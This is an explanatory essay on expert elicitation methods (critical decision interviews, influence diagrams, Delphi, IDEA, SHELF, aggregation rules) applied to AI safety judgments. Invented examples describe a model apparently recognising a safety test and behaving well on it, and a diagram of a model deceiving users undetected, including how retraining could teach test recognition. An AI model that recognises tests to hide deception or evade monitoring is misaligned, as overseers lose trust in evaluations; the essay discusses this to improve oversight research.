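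When a colleague asks how she knew, she says she always worries about models recognising tests. Many people in her field share that worry, and her answer doesn't explain why she acted on it this time.

An interviewer using the critical decision method has the researcher tell the story and then draws up a timeline with her. On Monday she read the summary and opened some transcripts of what the model wrote and did. At the eighth, she stopped and messaged a colleague that something was wrong. On Tuesday she argued for repeating the test, which would delay the release by a week. The interviewer asks about each of these moments.

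| Moment | Question | What she recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the transcripts | Why didn't you stop at the summary? | The model had barely improved on similar tests, so such a big improvement on this one seemed odd. |
| Stopping at the eighth | What were you looking at? | The model had explained at length why it was leaving the monitor on, though nobody had asked. It doesn't do that in ordinary coding work. |
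| Stopping at the eighth | Did anything else seem unusual? | All the files had the same creation time, which she had never seen in a real project. |
| Arguing for a repeat | What were you trying to achieve? | She wanted to know whether the result was good enough to base a release on. She wasn't trying to prove that the model was dangerous. |
| Arguing for a repeat | What else did you consider? | She thought of asking the model whether it had recognised the test, but she had no reason to trust its answer. |

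The interviewer then asks her where a novice would go wrong. She remembers a junior colleague who searched the transcripts for the word "test", found it in 11 of the 400 and decided that the other 389 were fine. He also asks whether she would have been suspicious if the files had looked realistic, and she says yes. That is a guess, so he leaves it out of the table he makes from her answers.

| Difficult part | Why it is difficult | Common error | Cues and strategies |
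|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a good result needs a closer look | Everyone is pleased with the result, and reading transcripts takes time | Relying on the summary | Compare it with similar tests, and look closer if only one has improved a lot |
| Judging whether the model recognised the test | A model can recognise a test without mentioning it | Searching for the word "test" and trusting every transcript without it | Look for explanations nobody asked for and for unrealistic files, and compare the model's behaviour with ordinary work |
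| Deciding what to do about the suspicion | Repeating the test causes delay, and the model's own account may be false | Asking the model and believing it | Repeat the test with real tasks |

A new colleague would learn much more from this than from hearing that the researcher always worries about models recognising tests. But the researcher may have noticed some of these cues only afterwards, so the interviewer can check the message she sent on Monday. If it mentions the long explanation but not the creation times, she may have noticed them later, while gathering arguments for Tuesday's meeting.

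The repeat also doesn't prove her explanation right. The real tasks may have been longer, for example, which would have given the model more to gain by switching off the monitor. To separate the two explanations, the team could keep the same tasks and change only the details that make them look like tests.

The team could check one of her cues by counting how often the model gives explanations nobody asked for. If it does so in 60% of tests but only 10% of ordinary jobs, the cue separates the two well. But the model might explain itself more in tests simply because they involve a monitor, so this difference would not settle whether it recognises that it is being tested.

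### When nobody knows the outcome

The researcher in the invented example had a second result to compare with the first. Many safety judgements have no such comparison, and the critical decision method handles them poorly because it works best on incidents with a known outcome. Experts may also prefer to talk about incidents that ended well for them. Suppose a researcher has distrusted 20 reassuring results during her career. Other people rechecked only five, and she was right about three of them. An interviewer who asks for a memorable case will probably hear about one of those three. He is less likely to hear about the two she got wrong, and nobody can tell him whether she was right about the other 15.

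If he asks about one of those 15, he can still fill in a table that looks just as convincing. The typhoid physician who infected his own patients could no doubt have described in detail, in an interview, how an infected tongue feels. Careful questions might do harm by turning a vague hunch into a confidently stated list of cues that other people then learn.

Brown and colleagues consider the objection that experts may invent reasons afterwards to justify their decisions. They answer that this misunderstands the method, which is meant to find out how someone dealt with a situation. In their view, it isn't the interviewer's job to judge whether the expert chose well, and in complex work there may be no objective way to tell. This is a reasonable answer if one wants to know how safety researchers think, although invented reasons would still be a problem. The answer doesn't help someone who wants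 to know whether to rely on the researchers' judgement.

One remedy is to choose cases that have since been resolved, such as experiments that other researchers failed to replicate. An interviewer could talk both to people who doubted the original result and to people who believed it. The interviewer should look for reviews, messages or predictions they wrote before the replication, since many people will later remember having had doubts. The failed replication may also be wrong, because the people repeating the experiment may have made a mistake. People also tend to replicate results that are famous or suspicious, so the cues that work on these may work less well on ordinary papers.

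Retracted claims are another source, but many would teach an interviewer little. The useful ones come from papers that themselves contained signs of the problem. If a paper was withdrawn because of an error in unpublished code, no reader could have spotted the error, and anyone who distrusted the paper was right by luck.

A better remedy is to replay solved cases with the outcome hidden. An organiser could collect 20 results that other people have since checked, half of which held up, and remove anything that gives away the answer. Researchers would think aloud as they read each result, say how likely it was to hold up, and then go through it again in a simulation interview. This avoids hindsight bias and most of the problems with memory. It also gives each researcher a score, and someone guessing at random would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

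The cases have to be obscure enough that the researchers don't already know what happened, yet similar to their real work. The investigator whom Schuster and colleagues interviewed criticised a well-known cybersecurity competition because its data were much tidier than the data at work, where the system recorded three billion events an hour. An organiser who tidies up safety-test transcripts in the same way may remove the details that experts rely on.

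Interviewing several experts also helps. Brown and colleagues cite guidelines that recommend at least three to five. If the experts all mention the same cue, it is less likely to be one person's quirk. But they may all have learned it from the same essay, so their agreement is weak evidence that the cue works. Their disagreements can be more useful because they can give the researchers something to test. For example, one researcher may trust a result because the model's written reasoning looks harmless, while another ignores the written reasoning altogether.

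These remedies work best together. If several researchers go through the same replayed cases, an analyst can compare the cues that high scorers and low scorers used. Cues that both groups mention may be common knowledge in the field but do little to separate good judges from bad ones. With five researchers and 20 cases, some differences would arise by chance, so the analyst would need to check promising cues on new cases.

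None of this is possible when estimating the chance of losing control of AI systems, because there are no solved cases to go back over. Interviewers can still ask researchers which incidents shaped their views, and may get accurate memories of smaller failures. But researchers have no catastrophe to remember, so if they are asked how those failures could grow into one, they can only give their theory of how it would happen.

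## How do mental-model methods map what experts believe about a risk?

A researcher's theory of how small failures could grow into a catastrophe is worth recording even if there is no past catastrophe to check it against. Mental-model methods record the theory as a diagram of what affects what. Other people can then see which steps the theory relies on and compare it with another researcher's.

Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed the best-known of these methods to help people write better leaflets and warnings about risks. They reasoned that a writer needs to understand both the risk and what readers already believe about it. Their method therefore starts with what experts know and then compares lay people's beliefs with it.

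### From an expert diagram to a tested message

First, the analyst works with experts to build an influence diagram of the risk. Decision analysts had invented these diagrams to explain uncertain decisions compactly to the people making them. According to *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk*, a chapter of the four researchers' 2001 book, no single expert needs to know everything in the diagram. For radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, a geologist may know where the gas comes from, a builder how it gets indoors and a doctor what it does to the lungs. Experts also know far more than a householder needs, so the analyst keeps only what matters for the householder's decisions.

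Next, an interviewer finds out what lay people believe. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) explain in *Mental Models Interviews* that the analyst must have nearly finished the diagram by this point, because it determines which topics the interview covers. But the interviewer tries to introduce as few of his own ideas and terms as possible. He might begin with "Tell me about radon" and follow up on whatever the person mentions. If he asked whether radon comes in through cracks in the floor, people who had never thought about it might say yes.

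The analyst then codes the interviews by comparing each statement with the diagram. Some statements match it, some contradict it, and others concern things missing from it, either because they are irrelevant or because the experts forgot them. The analyst also looks for parts of the diagram that interviewees never mention.

A few dozen interviews can show which beliefs exist, but not how common they are. If one person in ten holds a belief, 20 interviews have an 88% chance of turning it up. But if two of the 20 people mention it, the true share could easily be from 1% to 32%. The fourth step is therefore to give a much larger sample a questionnaire about the beliefs that came up in the interviews.

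Finally, the analyst writes a message that fills the important gaps and corrects the important mistakes, and tests whether readers can use it.

### What people had wrong about radon

In 1987, experts in a US Environmental Protection Agency study ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of a list of 31 environmental problems. In *Risk Perceptions*, Ann Bostrom contrasts this with polls from around the same time, in which the public ranked indoor air pollution much lower and worried most about chemical waste and water pollution.

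The rankings didn't show why the two groups disagreed. People might have thought radon was harmless, or that they could do nothing about it, and each belief would call for a different leaflet.

In interviews that Bostrom, Fischhoff and Morgan published in 1992, most people knew that radon is a gas that comes from underground and that they could test for it. Some wrongly believed that it harms plants or causes breast cancer. The most important gap was that people often did not mention radioactive decay, and some thought that radon would contaminate a house permanently. Half of the radon actually decays in under four days, so the level soon falls once the owner keeps more from getting in.

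Someone who thinks radon ruins a house permanently has a sensible reason not to test for it. A bad result would make the house hard to sell, and she would believe she couldn't fix the problem. Telling her more about lung cancer would frighten her without giving her a reason to buy a test.

*Designing Risk Communications* (Atman, Bostrom and colleagues, 1994) used the method to produce two radon brochures. *Evaluating Risk Communications* (Bostrom, Atman and colleagues, 1994) compared three brochures by having readers think aloud, solve problems and take a true-false test on which they could say how unsure they were. Morgan later reported that readers of the two new brochures and of the agency's own recalled simple facts equally well. But readers of the new ones did much better when they had to advise a neighbour whose house had a high reading, a difference that a recall test alone would have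 missed.

### A diagram for undetected deception

The first step is the most useful for AI safety, because the aim is to map the researchers' own beliefs. Suppose an analyst wants to know how Mina, a researcher, thinks a company could release a model that deceives its users without anyone noticing for three months. Mina and the diagram below are invented.

| Node | Type | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
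| Reward for pleasing answers: training favours answers people like over true ones | Uncertain factor | None |
| Tendency to deceive: the model misleads users when this helps it complete a task | Uncertain factor | Reward for pleasing answers |
| Test recognition: the model can tell tests from real use | Uncertain factor | None |
| Amount of testing before release | Decision | None |
| Test result: the tests reveal deception, or they don't | Uncertain factor | Tendency to deceive, test recognition, amount of testing |
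| Release | Decision | Test result |
| Monitoring: how closely the company checks the model in use | Decision | None |
| Undetected deception for three months | Outcome | Tendency to deceive, release, monitoring |

An arrow into an uncertain factor or an outcome means that the probability of that factor or outcome depends on whatever the arrow comes from. An arrow into a decision means that the people deciding will know the information the arrow comes from. Leaving out an arrow is also a claim. Mina has no arrow between test recognition and the tendency to deceive, so learning that a model can recognise tests would not change how likely she thinks the model is to deceive.

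The interviewer should start with an open question, such as "How could this happen?", and draw only what Mina mentions. He can then ask about each arrow, marking which ones she volunteered and which came up only because he asked. For most arrows, he asks her to imagine one thing changing while everything else stays the same.

| Arrow | Question | Mina's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for pleasing answers → tendency to deceive | If two models differed only in this reward, would one deceive more? | Yes. People can't check every answer, so some false ones earn a reward. |
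| Tendency to deceive → test result | What would testers see if the model did deceive? | It would say it had finished a task when the records showed it hadn't. |
| Test recognition → test result | Would it matter if a deceptive model recognised the test? | Very much. It could behave well until release. |
| Amount of testing → test result | What would another month of tests add? | Quite a lot, unless the model recognises them all. |
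| Test result → release | What would the company do after a bad result? | Retrain the model and test it again. |
| Tendency to deceive → undetected deception | If the tests missed the problem, would anything else prevent it? | Not before release. |
| Release → undetected deception | Could this happen without a release? | No, because the model would have no users. |
| Monitoring → undetected deception | Who would notice, and how? | Someone who compared the model's reports with the records. |

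Mina's answer about another month of tests shows that two arrows in the diagram interact. How much the extra testing helps depends on whether the model recognises the tests, so nobody could estimate the effect of one without considering the other. Her answer about retraining reveals a loop missing from the diagram. Influence diagrams don't allow loops, so the interviewer would have to add a second round of training and testing as separate nodes.

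The interviewer could finish by asking the expert to imagine that the deception has happened and to name any causes missing from the diagram. She might say that the company released the model early because a competitor was about to release one. The interviewer would then add an arrow from competition to the release decision.

### When two experts draw different diagrams

Suppose the interviewer shows the same nodes to a colleague, Tom, who adds an arrow from the amount of testing to test recognition. He expects the company to retrain the model on whatever the tests catch, which could teach the model to recognize tests.

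In Tom's diagram, more testing catches more deception but may also make the remaining deception harder to find, so it could do more harm than good. Mina's diagram includes only the benefits of testing, so she could not represent Tom's worry even by changing every probability in it.

Tom also adds a node for the model's general ability, with arrows to both the tendency to deceive and test recognition. Suppose he and Mina agree that there is a 20% chance that the model tends to deceive and a 50% chance that it can recognise tests. Mina treats these as independent, so she gets a 10% chance that both are true (0.2 × 0.5). If Tom thinks that any model able enough to deceive people can also recognise tests, he gets 20%. A survey covering only the two separate probabilities would not have revealed this disagreement.

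The interviewer can find this disagreement without asking for a number. He asks Mina and Tom whether learning that a model deceives people would make them more confident that it recognises tests. Mina says no and Tom says yes.

Two experts may also mean different things by the same node. If Tom counts flattery as deception and Mina doesn't, they will disagree about how common deception is even if they expect the same behaviour. The interviewer should settle what each node means before asking about the arrows.

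Real experts also appear to disagree about structure. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on a popular podcast. They compare, for example, Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of a superintelligent AI is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree on what AI can currently do.

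LeCun argues that developers will find countermeasures as they always have, and that personal AI assistants will block manipulation by other AI systems as spam filters block junk mail. A diagram of his argument would need a node for these defences. Yampolskiy argues that AI systems will eventually modify themselves and that people will get no second chance after a failure. His diagram would need a node for whether people can recover. Asking both men for the probability of a catastrophe would show how much their estimates differ, but not that they picture different processes.

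### The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project

The most ambitious attempt to map AI safety researchers' beliefs in this way is the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander. It set out to extend a diagram of the field's main disagreements that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew in 2019. Earlier, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) used published work to map how AI systems that keep improving themselves could cause a disaster, but gave no probabilities.

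Different team members built different parts of the new map. They relied mainly on published arguments and their own understanding before asking outside researchers for comments. The map in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) starts with general beliefs about AI and analogies with things such as human evolution. It then covers how developers might build highly capable systems, how fast those systems might improve, how safety research could help, and how people could lose control.

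For example, researchers disagree about whether highly capable AI systems will pursue their own goals. Systems that do are more likely to try to modify themselves or design successors. If they succeed, their abilities might improve very quickly, which affects the chance of a catastrophe. Someone who doubts the first step can use the map to see which later conclusions depend on it.

An arrow in the map means that learning about one thing should change the probability assigned to another, whether or not the first causes the second. Hearing a fire alarm, for example, should raise the estimated chance of a fire, but removing the alarm won't put the fire out. To predict what a safety measure would achieve, a reader therefore has to check which arrows are causal.

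The project's leaders hoped to eventually add experts' probabilities to the map and calculate the chance of each outcome. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, one of their posts, explains why they didn't start with probabilities. Asking experts when human-level AI will arrive is unhelpful if they define it differently or reject the concept. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a "mesa-optimizer", roughly a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. People who don't worry about mesa-optimizers may not understand a question about them well enough to answer it, so the answers would come mostly from people who do worry.

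The team therefore tried pile sorting, a method from anthropology. The interviewer gives a researcher cards with terms from AI safety and asks her to group them in whatever way seems useful. She can add cards or put the same term in two groups, and the interviewer asks why she grouped the terms as she did. He can then compare her groups with other people's before anyone draws arrows between terms.

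At the time of the post, the team had tried pile sorting only on its own members, had no good way to summarise the results except through long discussion, and had not decided who should count as an expert. The 2022 report describes an initial version of the software that accepts probability estimates. This is still far from having a panel of experts approve the diagram's structure and supply their own probabilities.

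Manheim (2021) explains in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* that the team also treated readers' comments as a kind of elicitation. The eight posts in the series drew 26 comments on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, but none on the post about elicitation. Readers could also comment elsewhere, but people who choose to comment on a long technical post are unlikely to represent the whole field.

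Another weakness of building the map from published arguments is that people often leave out steps that seem obvious to them. Koçak and colleagues estimated that about three-quarters of the conclusions on the podcast relied on at least one unstated premise, and that speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated. They used language models to infer the missing premises, so the figures are rough, and written arguments may be more complete than conversation. Still, an interviewer can ask a researcher what she took for granted instead of having to guess from a text.

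The project's main achievement is putting many scattered arguments on one map. Two researchers could use it to check whether they disagree about how an AI catastrophe would happen or only about how likely the steps are. The map shows the debate as the team understood it, and it does not record how many researchers hold each view.

### What ratings leave out

A much larger study, *Charting the AI perception gap* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, AI & Society, April 2026), compared the views of 1,110 members of the German public with those of 119 academic AI experts, mostly from Germany and the Netherlands. It first appeared in 2024 as a preprint titled *Misalignments in AI Perception*. Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 short scenarios about the next ten years, such as AI creating many jobs or coming to see humans as a threat. They used six-point scales to rate how likely, how risky and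 how beneficial each scenario was, and how good or bad it was overall.

On average, the experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did, and felt more positive about them. Perceived risk counted about half as much as perceived benefit in predicting the public's overall view of how good or bad a scenario was, but only a third as much in predicting the experts' view. Petrova (2026), writing about the study for the news site PsyPost in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, adds that the experts' ratings varied more from one scenario to another than the public's did. Both groups liked the idea of AI making medical diagnoses and worried about criminals using AI.

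Because participants did not say what they thought would cause what, the study is not a map of the two groups' mental models in the sense used by Morgan and his colleagues, although Petrova describes it as one. Two people may both rate "AI considers humans as a threat" as very risky, one because he expects armies to build robots that fire on people, the other because she expects an AI system to resist being switched off. They would draw different diagrams and want different safeguards. The ratings can't show whether the public is missing something the experts know, as the radon interviews did, or whether the two groups simply care about different things.

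The 119 academics are also not a sample of AI safety researchers. People can be experts on AI in medicine or manufacturing without having studied how systems might escape human control, so the study is poor evidence of what safety researchers believe. Each person rated 15 scenarios, so only about 25 experts rated each scenario. The data also date from early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release, and both groups may have changed their minds since.

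### Without an agreed expert model

Morgan and his colleagues could mark a belief about radon as wrong because scientists agreed on how radon decays. AI safety researchers have no agreed model to check beliefs against. Jackson and colleagues observe that experts disagree about both the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the values of the key quantities in them.

An analyst who used Mina's diagram as the standard would code Tom's extra arrow as a mistake, but if he used Tom's, he would code the missing arrow as a gap in Mina's understanding. The result would depend on whose diagram he chose, even though it would look like a measurement of who understood the risk better.

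Experts on older risks disagreed too. Bostrom cites a study in which life scientists judged nuclear power and radioactive waste riskier than other scientists did, and university scientists saw more risk than scientists working as business consultants. But experts can disagree this way while accepting the same diagram, for example if one judges a risk by its worst possible outcome and another by its average harm. In AI safety, researchers also disagree about which arrows belong in the diagram.

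When experts disagree, an analyst can keep their diagrams side by side and code each statement as belonging to Mina's, Tom's, both or neither, without deciding who is right. Statements that fit neither may be the most interesting, because they could be confusion or an idea that both experts missed.

Researchers in other fields have compared people's maps without a standard to judge them against. *Differences in perceived sources of uncertainty in natural hazards science advice* (2024) describes interviews in New Zealand with 31 people about where uncertainty in the science of hazards such as earthquakes comes from. The participants wrote their answers on sticky notes, grouped them and drew links between the groups. People with more scientific training tended to produce better-organised maps, though a well-organised map can still be wrong. Scientists focused on formal models of risk and likelihood,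 while lay people focused more on control and safety.

Keeping several diagrams is most useful when someone has to make a decision. In both Mina's and Tom's diagrams, closer monitoring makes undetected deception less likely, so the company has a reason to monitor more closely whoever is right. More testing helps in Mina's diagram but might backfire in Tom's. The company could set aside some tests whose results it never uses for retraining, which would address much of Tom's worry and lose little if Mina is right.

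Keeping every possible diagram soon becomes impractical, because each arrow that researchers disagree about doubles the number of diagrams, and six such arrows produce 64. An analyst can shorten the list by keeping only diagrams that somebody believes and arrows that would change the decision.

Combining the diagrams by majority vote is riskier. Suppose three researchers consider three arrows, and each accepts a different pair. Every arrow then has two votes out of three, so the combined diagram includes all three arrows, although no researcher accepts more than two.

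Researchers can also test some of the disputed arrows, so side-by-side diagrams don't all deserve equal weight. To test Tom's arrow, a company could train two copies of a small model, retrain only one of them on the deception that the tests catch, and see which copy gets better at recognising tests. Nobody can yet test the arrows about regaining control in this way, so rival diagrams of that step must stay side by side for now.

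## How are numerical estimates taken from a panel of experts?

Once researchers agree on what a step in a diagram means, an organiser can ask them for a numerical estimate of it. If he words the question badly, the numbers will be useless. Two experts who expect the same future could give opposite answers to "Will AI be dangerous?" One may say yes because chatbots sometimes give harmful medical advice, and the other may say no because she doesn't expect AI to wipe out humanity.

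A usable question specifies a quantity, a date and a rule for working out the answer, so that two people would later agree on the answer. For example, an organiser could name a public database of AI incidents and ask what percentage of the incidents added during 2027 will involve an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) doing something its user had explicitly forbidden. The rule might be that on 31 March 2028 two people who haven't seen the estimates will classify each incident from its published report, and a third will settle any disagreements. The rule should also cover what happens if the database closes.

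This question covers only a small part of what people mean by danger, and the answer depends partly on which incidents get reported. An organiser who wants to know about danger in general therefore needs several narrow questions, some of which can be about larger harms. For example, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* aims to estimate quantities such as the probability that cyberattacks using AI will cause more than a given amount of damage in a year.

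Experts can interpret a definition differently even when it includes numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* counted either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. The researchers acknowledge that experts may have focused on different kinds of harm, and that slightly different thresholds could have moved some risks across the 10% cutoff.

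Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 14 questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. Although the agencies that collect the data had checked the wording, two questions were ambiguous, which seems to have caused large differences between the answers. Nobody could settle another question, about stranded turtles, because the method of recording them changed during the study. An organiser can catch some of these problems early by asking two colleagues to settle each question for a few invented outcomes and checking whether they agree.

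### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

In an ordinary meeting, a junior researcher who privately thinks a risk is 30% may say 10% after a famous colleague has said 5%. The anonymous rounds of the Delphi method are meant to prevent this deference to status. The experts communicate only through a facilitator, who removes the names from their estimates and reasons. According to Lorenz and Fritz, three rounds typically take three to four months.

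Delphi handles misunderstandings less well. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, point out that experts who can't talk to each other have trouble discovering that they read the question differently. They describe one Delphi study that had long delays, possibly for this reason.

The IDEA protocol keeps the private estimates but adds a discussion. The experts investigate the question on their own and answer it. They then see everyone's answers, usually under code names, and discuss what the question means and what evidence they relied on. Finally, they answer again in private, and an analyst combines the second answers mathematically. The experts don't have to agree, so one who still thinks the others are wrong can give a different final estimate. The discussion is meant to catch misread questions, and the question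 format is meant to reduce overconfidence.

In the reef study, participants predicted how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count on one reef during a two-minute survey. In one group, one person's best guess was so high that the group's average was 10.16, although everyone else guessed 0.5 or less. After the discussion, three people changed their answers, including the one with the high guess, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. Without a discussion, the analyst would have had to choose between keeping an average distorted by one guess and throwing out an expert's answer because it looked odd.

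In the Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF), a facilitator guides the group to a single probability distribution, which shows how likely each possible value is. Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF because false assumptions can easily go unstated or unchallenged, according to the University of Sheffield's *Approaching uncertainty*.

Each expert first gives her own probability distribution. For the question about forbidden actions, she might say that the true percentage is equally likely to be above or below 20%, and then split each half into two equally likely ranges, at 12% and 32%. The facilitator shows the group all the distributions and asks people to explain the differences. The group then has to agree on one distribution.

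Experts who still disagree may find it impossible to reach a shared judgement if they think it has to match what each of them believes. In SHELF, the group therefore considers what an imaginary "rational impartial observer" would reasonably believe after hearing the whole discussion, an approach taught in *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan, 2023). If one expert expects 5% and another 50%, both might accept that the observer would be very unsure.

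A single distribution is convenient to use in a risk model. But Hanea and colleagues object that nobody can later check or reproduce how the group arrived at it, and that groups seeking consensus are prone to overconfidence and groupthink. Keeping the individual distributions and a record of the arguments would partly answer this objection. Readers would still find it hard to tell whether the group had worked out what an impartial observer would think or had followed its most persuasive member.

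### The four-step question

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, recommend asking for a quantity in four steps. Suppose an expert answers the question about forbidden actions like this:

- Lowest plausible percentage: 10%
- Highest plausible percentage: 40%
- Best guess: 20%
- Confidence that the true percentage lies between the lowest and the highest: 60%

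Experts give their best guess third, after the lower and upper limits, because people who give it first tend to set limits too close to it. Asking for the limits first also makes experts think about why the figure might be unusually low or high. Asking for "plausible" limits discourages useless answers such as 0% and 100%. Experts usually have to state at least 50% confidence that their range contains the truth, since 30% confidence would mean the truth is probably outside it.

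Another expert might give a range she is 90% sure of, so an analyst can't compare the two ranges directly. He converts them all to the same level of confidence, often 80%. If B is the best guess, L the lowest value, U the highest, C the expert's confidence and S the standard level, the new limits are:

- lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C
- upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

Here S/C is 80/60, or about 1.33. The best guess stays at 20%, the lower limit becomes 20 − 10 × 1.33, or about 7%, and the upper limit becomes 20 + 20 × 1.33, or about 47%.

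The stretch assumes that confidence grows in proportion to the width of the range. If this held all the way to 100%, the limits would be about 3% and 53%, and the expert would be ruling out everything beyond them, which she probably wouldn't want to do. If her uncertainty tailed off on each side like a bell curve, the analyst would need to stretch the range by a factor of about 1.52 instead of 1.33, which gives limits of about 5% and 50%.

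For small percentages, the formula can give a negative lower limit. An expert who gives a lowest value of 0.1% and a best guess of 1%, with 60% confidence, gets a lower limit of −0.2%. The analyst raises this to zero, although the expert had said that anything below 0.1% was implausible.

Hemming and colleagues defend the method as a simple way to let experts compare their ranges before the discussion. An expert who thinks the stretched range misrepresents her view can change it in the second round. They also cite research showing that asking experts how confident they are, and then converting every range to 80% confidence, makes them less overconfident.

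The fourth step doesn't work well for a single event, such as an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050. The expert would have to say how confident she is in her own probability, and it isn't clear what would make that confidence correct. For such events, IDEA therefore uses three steps and asks only for the lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes how researchers used this version to judge how likely social science findings are to replicate.

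### Combining the answers

Suppose three experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 50%. Their mean is 20.3% and their median, the middle estimate, is 10%. Another option is the geometric mean of the odds, which takes three steps:

- Turn each probability into odds by dividing it by the probability that the event won't happen. This gives 1/99, 1/9 and 1.
- Multiply the odds together and take the cube root, because there are three experts. The result is about 0.104.
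- Turn this back into a probability by dividing it by one plus itself. 0.104/1.104 is 9.4%.

Changing one person's estimate shows how differently the rules treat an extreme view.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 10% | 9.4% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 33.7% | 10% | 17.8% |
| Nine experts at 40%, one at 60% | 42% | 40% | 42% |
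| Nine experts at 0.1%, one at 20% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.17% |

When experts estimate the probability of a bad outcome, dividing the lowest estimate by a hundred barely changes the mean, but a single very high estimate can raise it a lot. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are. The geometric mean of odds responds to extreme estimates in both directions, and a single estimate of exactly 0% makes the result zero regardless of the other estimates.

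The last two rows show why the choice of rule matters most for rare catastrophes. In both, one expert is about 20 percentage points above the other nine. The three rules nearly agree when the others say 40%, but when the others say 0.1%, the mean is about 20 times the median, and the one high estimate accounts for 96% of the mean. In that second case, a company that refuses to release a model if the risk is above 1% would hold it back under the mean but release it under either of the other rules.

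There is a good argument for the mean if one thinks that only one expert has the right figure but has no idea which. Giving each of the three experts a one-third chance of being right produces the mean, 20.3%. On this view, the most worried expert should dominate the result, because most of the danger comes from the possibility that she is right.

The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence more consistently than the arithmetic mean of probabilities. Suppose new evidence doubles each of the three experts' odds of a catastrophe. The geometric mean of their odds also doubles, whether the analyst combines the estimates before or after the update. With the arithmetic mean, the result is 28.9% if the experts update first, but 33.8% if the analyst averages first and then doubles the odds.

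Experiments offer some guidance on combining estimates of ordinary quantities. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich answered six factual questions. One was how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006, and the correct answer was 198. The students' mean was 838, because a few of them guessed far too high, while the median was 170 and the geometric mean 174. The geometric mean was closer than the mean to the correct answer on all six questions, though it was always too low and the mean always too high.

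This suggests being careful with the mean when experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude, as they often do for rare catastrophes. But the students were guessing quantities with no upper limit, unlike probabilities. Lorenz and colleagues also knew the answers, whereas nobody can check which rule comes closest to the true probability of an AI catastrophe. It is therefore sensible to choose a rule before seeing the estimates, and to publish the individual figures so that readers can try the other rules.

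Most users of IDEA combine the experts' ranges by averaging the lower limits and then the upper limits. If one expert says 1% to 3% and another says 40% to 60%, the average range is 20.5% to 31.5%, which neither of them believes. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that in two large comparisons this method performed poorly compared with fitting a distribution to each expert's answers and combining the distributions. They still recommend averaging for now because it is quick and participants understand it.

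These rules all count every expert equally. An analyst can instead give more weight to those who did better on seed questions.

### Does discussion make the estimates better?

The reef study could test this because most of the outcomes were known within months. Hemming and colleagues divided 76 people at random into eight groups, showed each group its members' first answers and had them exchange comments by email for ten days. Fifty-eight people stayed for the second round. Of the 44 who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall and eight became less accurate.

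The groups' ranges also improved. A typical group's 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% after it, a gain of only one question out of 13. The ranges were no wider on average, so the groups had not improved simply by being vaguer.

The groups' average estimates improved less than their members' individual estimates. Six of the eight groups became slightly more accurate overall, but when a typical group's average changed, it moved closer to the truth only 52% of the time.

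This can happen because people can improve just by moving towards one another. Suppose the true figure is 20 and two experts guess 10 and 40. Their mean is 25. After talking, they change their guesses to 22 and 28. Both are now much closer to the truth, but their mean is still 25. In general, the squared error of a group's mean equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses, which measures how spread out they are:

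- Before: 250 − 225 = 25
- After: 34 − 9 = 25

The members' individual errors shrank, but their estimates also became more similar, so the remaining errors cancelled out less when the estimates were combined. A check on whether discussion brought in useful information should therefore look at whether the group's combined estimate improved, not just the individual ones. The combined estimate will usually improve if the people furthest from the truth move the most.

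In an experiment in Zurich, students answered each question five times and earned money for being close. Between rounds, they saw the other 11 students' answers for some questions, the average for others, and nothing for the rest. Seeing other people's numbers made their answers much more alike and made them more confident, but the groups' combined estimates did not become significantly more accurate.

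Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, challenged the conclusion that people should not see one another's estimates. They asked people in online networks to estimate quantities such as the calories in food. In decentralised networks, where no one had a special position, groups became more accurate even as their members' estimates became more alike. Groups in centralised networks became less accurate, according to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*. This supports Delphi's use of anonymity, because a panel that knows which estimate came from its most famous member is in effect a centralised network.

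Unlike the students in Zurich, who saw only numbers, IDEA panels also exchange reasons. Hanea and colleagues studied such panels in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Over four years, 150 people used IDEA to forecast a total of 155 events, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013, though nobody forecast more than 96. Most of those who changed their forecasts after discussion got better Brier scores. People who commented more and shared more sources also had better scores, though they may simply have been more conscientious.

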